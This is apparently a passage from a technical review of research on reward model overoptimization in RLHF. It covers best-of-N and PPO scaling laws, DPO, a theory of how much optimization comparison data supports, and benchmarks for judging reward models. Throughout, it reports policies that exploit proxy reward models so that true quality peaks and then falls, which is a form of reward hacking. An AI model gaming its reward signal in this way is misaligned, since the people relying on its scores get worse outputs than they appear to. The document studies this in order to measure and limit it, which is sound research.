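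For reinforcement learning, the peak's position is sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4. If the developers underestimate $\beta$ by 10%, they will stop at 11.5, and if they overestimate it by 10%, at 5.1. But the top of the curve is flat, so if the curve has the right shape, either mistake reduces the gain by at most 3%.

The evidence for the curve's shape is stronger for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then collected data up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new results well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after comparing several on their existing runs. That formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small distances.

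A limit for one setup may not carry over to another. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using 8,000 different ones did. PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so developers can't use a limit from one method for the other. Policy size mattered less, and a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

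A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between the gold score and distance from the initial policy. In PPO runs with different penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

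Fresh comparisons should help more. Suppose that developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model $k$ times, and that the policy moves $d/k$ each time with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Adding up the $k$ gains gives

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

In the example above, covering the distance to the old peak in two rounds instead of one would raise the gain there from 1.36 to 2.30. Under the formula, gains grow without limit as $k$ increases, because its slope at zero is infinite. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for large $k$ and did not test it. This approach needs new labels every round, unlike the corrected reward modeling described earlier, which reweights old comparisons.

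### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of the KL coefficient for each method. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

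Policies that were free to move far from the starting model often reached their highest win rate after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form that fits best-of-N, did about as well. The two formulas differ far beyond the peak, so these data don't show how fast performance falls there. Both also fall without limit, whereas a win rate can't go below zero.

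Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the responses that the comparisons leave out. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and people compare only the first two, preferring each once. If the starting model is equally likely to give either one, DPO's loss is the same for a policy that gives each of them 49.5% of the time as for one that gives each 1% of the time and the third 98%. The comparisons give no reason to prefer either policy. With real data, the outcome also depends on how the network generalizes, which the loss does not control.

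### How much data supports how much optimization

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026.

Their theory imagines a large pool of responses with independent, normally distributed rewards of standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. People compare $M$ pairs, chosen without knowing the prompt or the rewards. A policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting policy can then gain at most

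$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. First, when rewards are normally distributed, moving a distance $K$ can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good the data are. The second limit comes from the comparisons, which involve at most $2M$ responses. On average, no more than $2pM$ of these suit the prompt, and the highest of $m$ independent normal rewards is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average.

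Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a reward model that allow a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ when $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$ are both large. The $\sqrt{2M}$ appears because comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses takes about $M$ comparisons. They conclude that $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise $\log(pM)$ by only $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

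The theory doesn't give a stopping point for a particular project. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the two logarithms are 8.7 and 2.0, which correspond to about best-of-16,000 and best-of-20. Developers also can't look up $p$, a stylized measure of how much different prompts have in common. Aouad and colleagues describe the two bounds as within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of each other, which holds only in the limit of large $M$ with $p$ fixed; the factor in this example is 2.1.

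The theorem also doesn't predict that true reward will decline, only that optimization beyond a certain distance is useless. In the construction, the reward model scores each response by its expected true reward, given the labels. The policy's average score therefore equals its average true reward, so maximizing the score under a looser limit can't lower the true reward.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all N up to 8,192. The table shows the share of variance in these peaks that each of four growth curves explained ($R^2$). The researchers produced the noisy labels by drawing each choice from a Bradley-Terry model, which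 changed about a third of the choices.

| Growth with the number of comparisons | 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 1.7 billion, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.511 |

The results clearly support slow, logarithmic growth but barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The choice makes little difference when forecasting the peak. If both curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted improvement from 600 to 30 million is 1.59 times the improvement from 600 to 300,000 under $\sqrt{\log M}$, and 1.74 times under $\log M$.

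The forecast predicts the height of the peak but not the distance at which to stop. Aouad and colleagues located each peak from gold scores on the test prompts and report no fit for the distance at which it occurred, so their advice about $K$ is untested. They also increased the number of comparisons by going from two prompts to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Developers who collect one comparison per prompt might see a different curve.

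The fit is weak evidence for the theory behind the curve. In the theory, a policy gains only by choosing responses that people have already compared, but all the prompts and responses in the experiment were new, so every gain came from the reward model's ability to generalize. The experiment also used no human labels, and it selected or reweighted the starting model's responses instead of training policies.

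### Equal accuracy, different policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy predicts the quality of a policy trained against the reward model. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs.

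For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model. They measured the share of the possible gain that the proxy achieved:

$$\frac{\text{gold score with the proxy}-\text{gold score at the start}}{\text{gold score with the gold model}-\text{gold score at the start}}.$$

If the gold score starts at 0 and reaches 2 with the gold model but 1.5 with the proxy, the share is 0.75.

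The rank correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs with known preferences, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. The correlations are also less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs, because the 90 pairs involve only ten reward models. Those models differed in how many random label errors they learned from, whereas real reward models also differ in their systematic biases.

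If random noise were the only problem, accuracy would be enough. When the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, a reward model with accuracy $a$ delivers

$$\sin^2\big(180^\circ\times(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

units of true reward for each unit of score gained. That is 0.35 at 70% accuracy, 0.65 at 80% and 0.90 at 90%. Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically, and some of their pairs fell far from it. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as N grew. With another, it fell for nearly all the proxies.

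Measuring accuracy on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. In simulations with noisy labels and a fixed number of comparisons, the extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.

### Human votes on trained models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in place of the gold model. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different public reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model wrote 16 responses, and the response the reward model scored highest became the preferred one in a DPO pair. Over six days on Chatbot Arena, the team collected 12,190 votes on the nine trained models and a few others not trained this way.

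The starting model had an Arena score of 1178, and the trained models scored between 1172 and 1216, with 95% intervals of about ±10. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest (Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters), therefore produced no measurable improvement. On the usual Arena scale, the best trained model would beat the starting model about 55% of the time.

Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark that came out of this work, had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. Its best single predictor of those results was accuracy on 16,038 human preferences from the same site. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

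With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also examined many combinations of metrics and subjects, and the highest of many estimated correlations tends to exceed its true value. The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain, because they chose the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a narrow range of scores makes a correlation easy to distort.

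### Benchmarks predict best-of-N better than PPO

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. To test whether the scores predict performance, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question from seven other benchmarks. Each model's average result correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

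The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. Stronger models answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model made less difference, so the correlation may be lower for them.

They also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 reward models. It started with an average of 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
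|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy's own model family, with similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From a different starting model, or with different training prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the policy's average is 0.72 across all 17 published results, but −0.72 without the three reward models trained on reversed labels. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but developers who used it to choose among the others in this experiment would have chosen wrongly. Training against the reward model with the highest score, 72.9, barely changed the policy's average.

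The three reward models with the highest scores all came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and the Tulu policy share a base model and differ only in later training, so even a small difference in origin may matter. But three reward models are a small sample, and Malik and colleagues don't identify the mechanism.

Best-of-N is easier to predict because it chooses only among responses that the starting policy already gives, whereas PPO leads to new ones. The experiment may understate the problem, because Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint from each PPO run, which leaves out any later decline.

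### Accurate scores that train slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy gives each of two responses half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another, equally accurate, scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds that the policy gives the better response. If that response has probability $q$ and the gap between the scores is $\Delta$, the average score increases with $\theta$ at the rate $q(1-q)\Delta$. The rate is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0025 for the second, so training by plain gradient steps would take 100 times as long with the second.

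Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores among the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The time that training needs to raise the expected true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3},$$

however accurate the reward model is. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the variance too, so the researchers put all the reward models on a common scale in their experiments.

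The experiment used six reward models to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a seventh, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five of the six learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between scores. The table shows correlations with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data.

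| Measurement | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first two passes, training on some proxies worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from the proxies leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

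These correlations come from only six reward models. The rank correlation for reward variance was 0.71, which a random ranking of six items reaches about one time in 15. The researchers also built one of the six models to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which lowers the correlations for accuracy. They note that accuracy is not always negatively correlated with improvement.

Reward variance is easy to measure, because developers just sample several responses to each prompt and score them. But a reward model can have a high variance because it is wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most for every starting policy, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the starting policy. Razin and colleagues prove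 that the ranking of reward models can reverse from one starting policy to another, so no single ranking can be right for every policy.

### Forecasting a new policy

None of these studies gives an error bound for a policy trained in a new setup, such as one with a different starting model or training algorithm. Even within one setup, predictions can be imprecise when the correlation is high. If the correlation between benchmark scores and Arena scores is 0.77 for the nine models that Frick and colleagues trained, a regression line through those nine would predict the Arena score of a tenth, similar model to within about 30 points either way, with 95% confidence. The nine Arena scores span only 44 points.

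Fitted curves are more useful between measurements than beyond them. For example, the best-of-N curve with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ peaks at $d=2$. If developers measure the true gain at distances 0.5 and 1, using 400 human ratings for each, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, then each gain has a standard error of 0.05, assuming the starting policy's value is known exactly. The resulting estimate of $\beta$ has a standard error of 0.22, so the data are compatible with a curve that never peaks.

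If the developers instead measure the gain at distances 1 and 3, on either side of the peak, the standard error of $\beta$ falls to 0.026. Reaching the same precision from the two shorter distances would take about 29,000 ratings at each. However, the measurement at distance 3 requires a policy that is already past the peak, and both calculations assume that the formula is correct.
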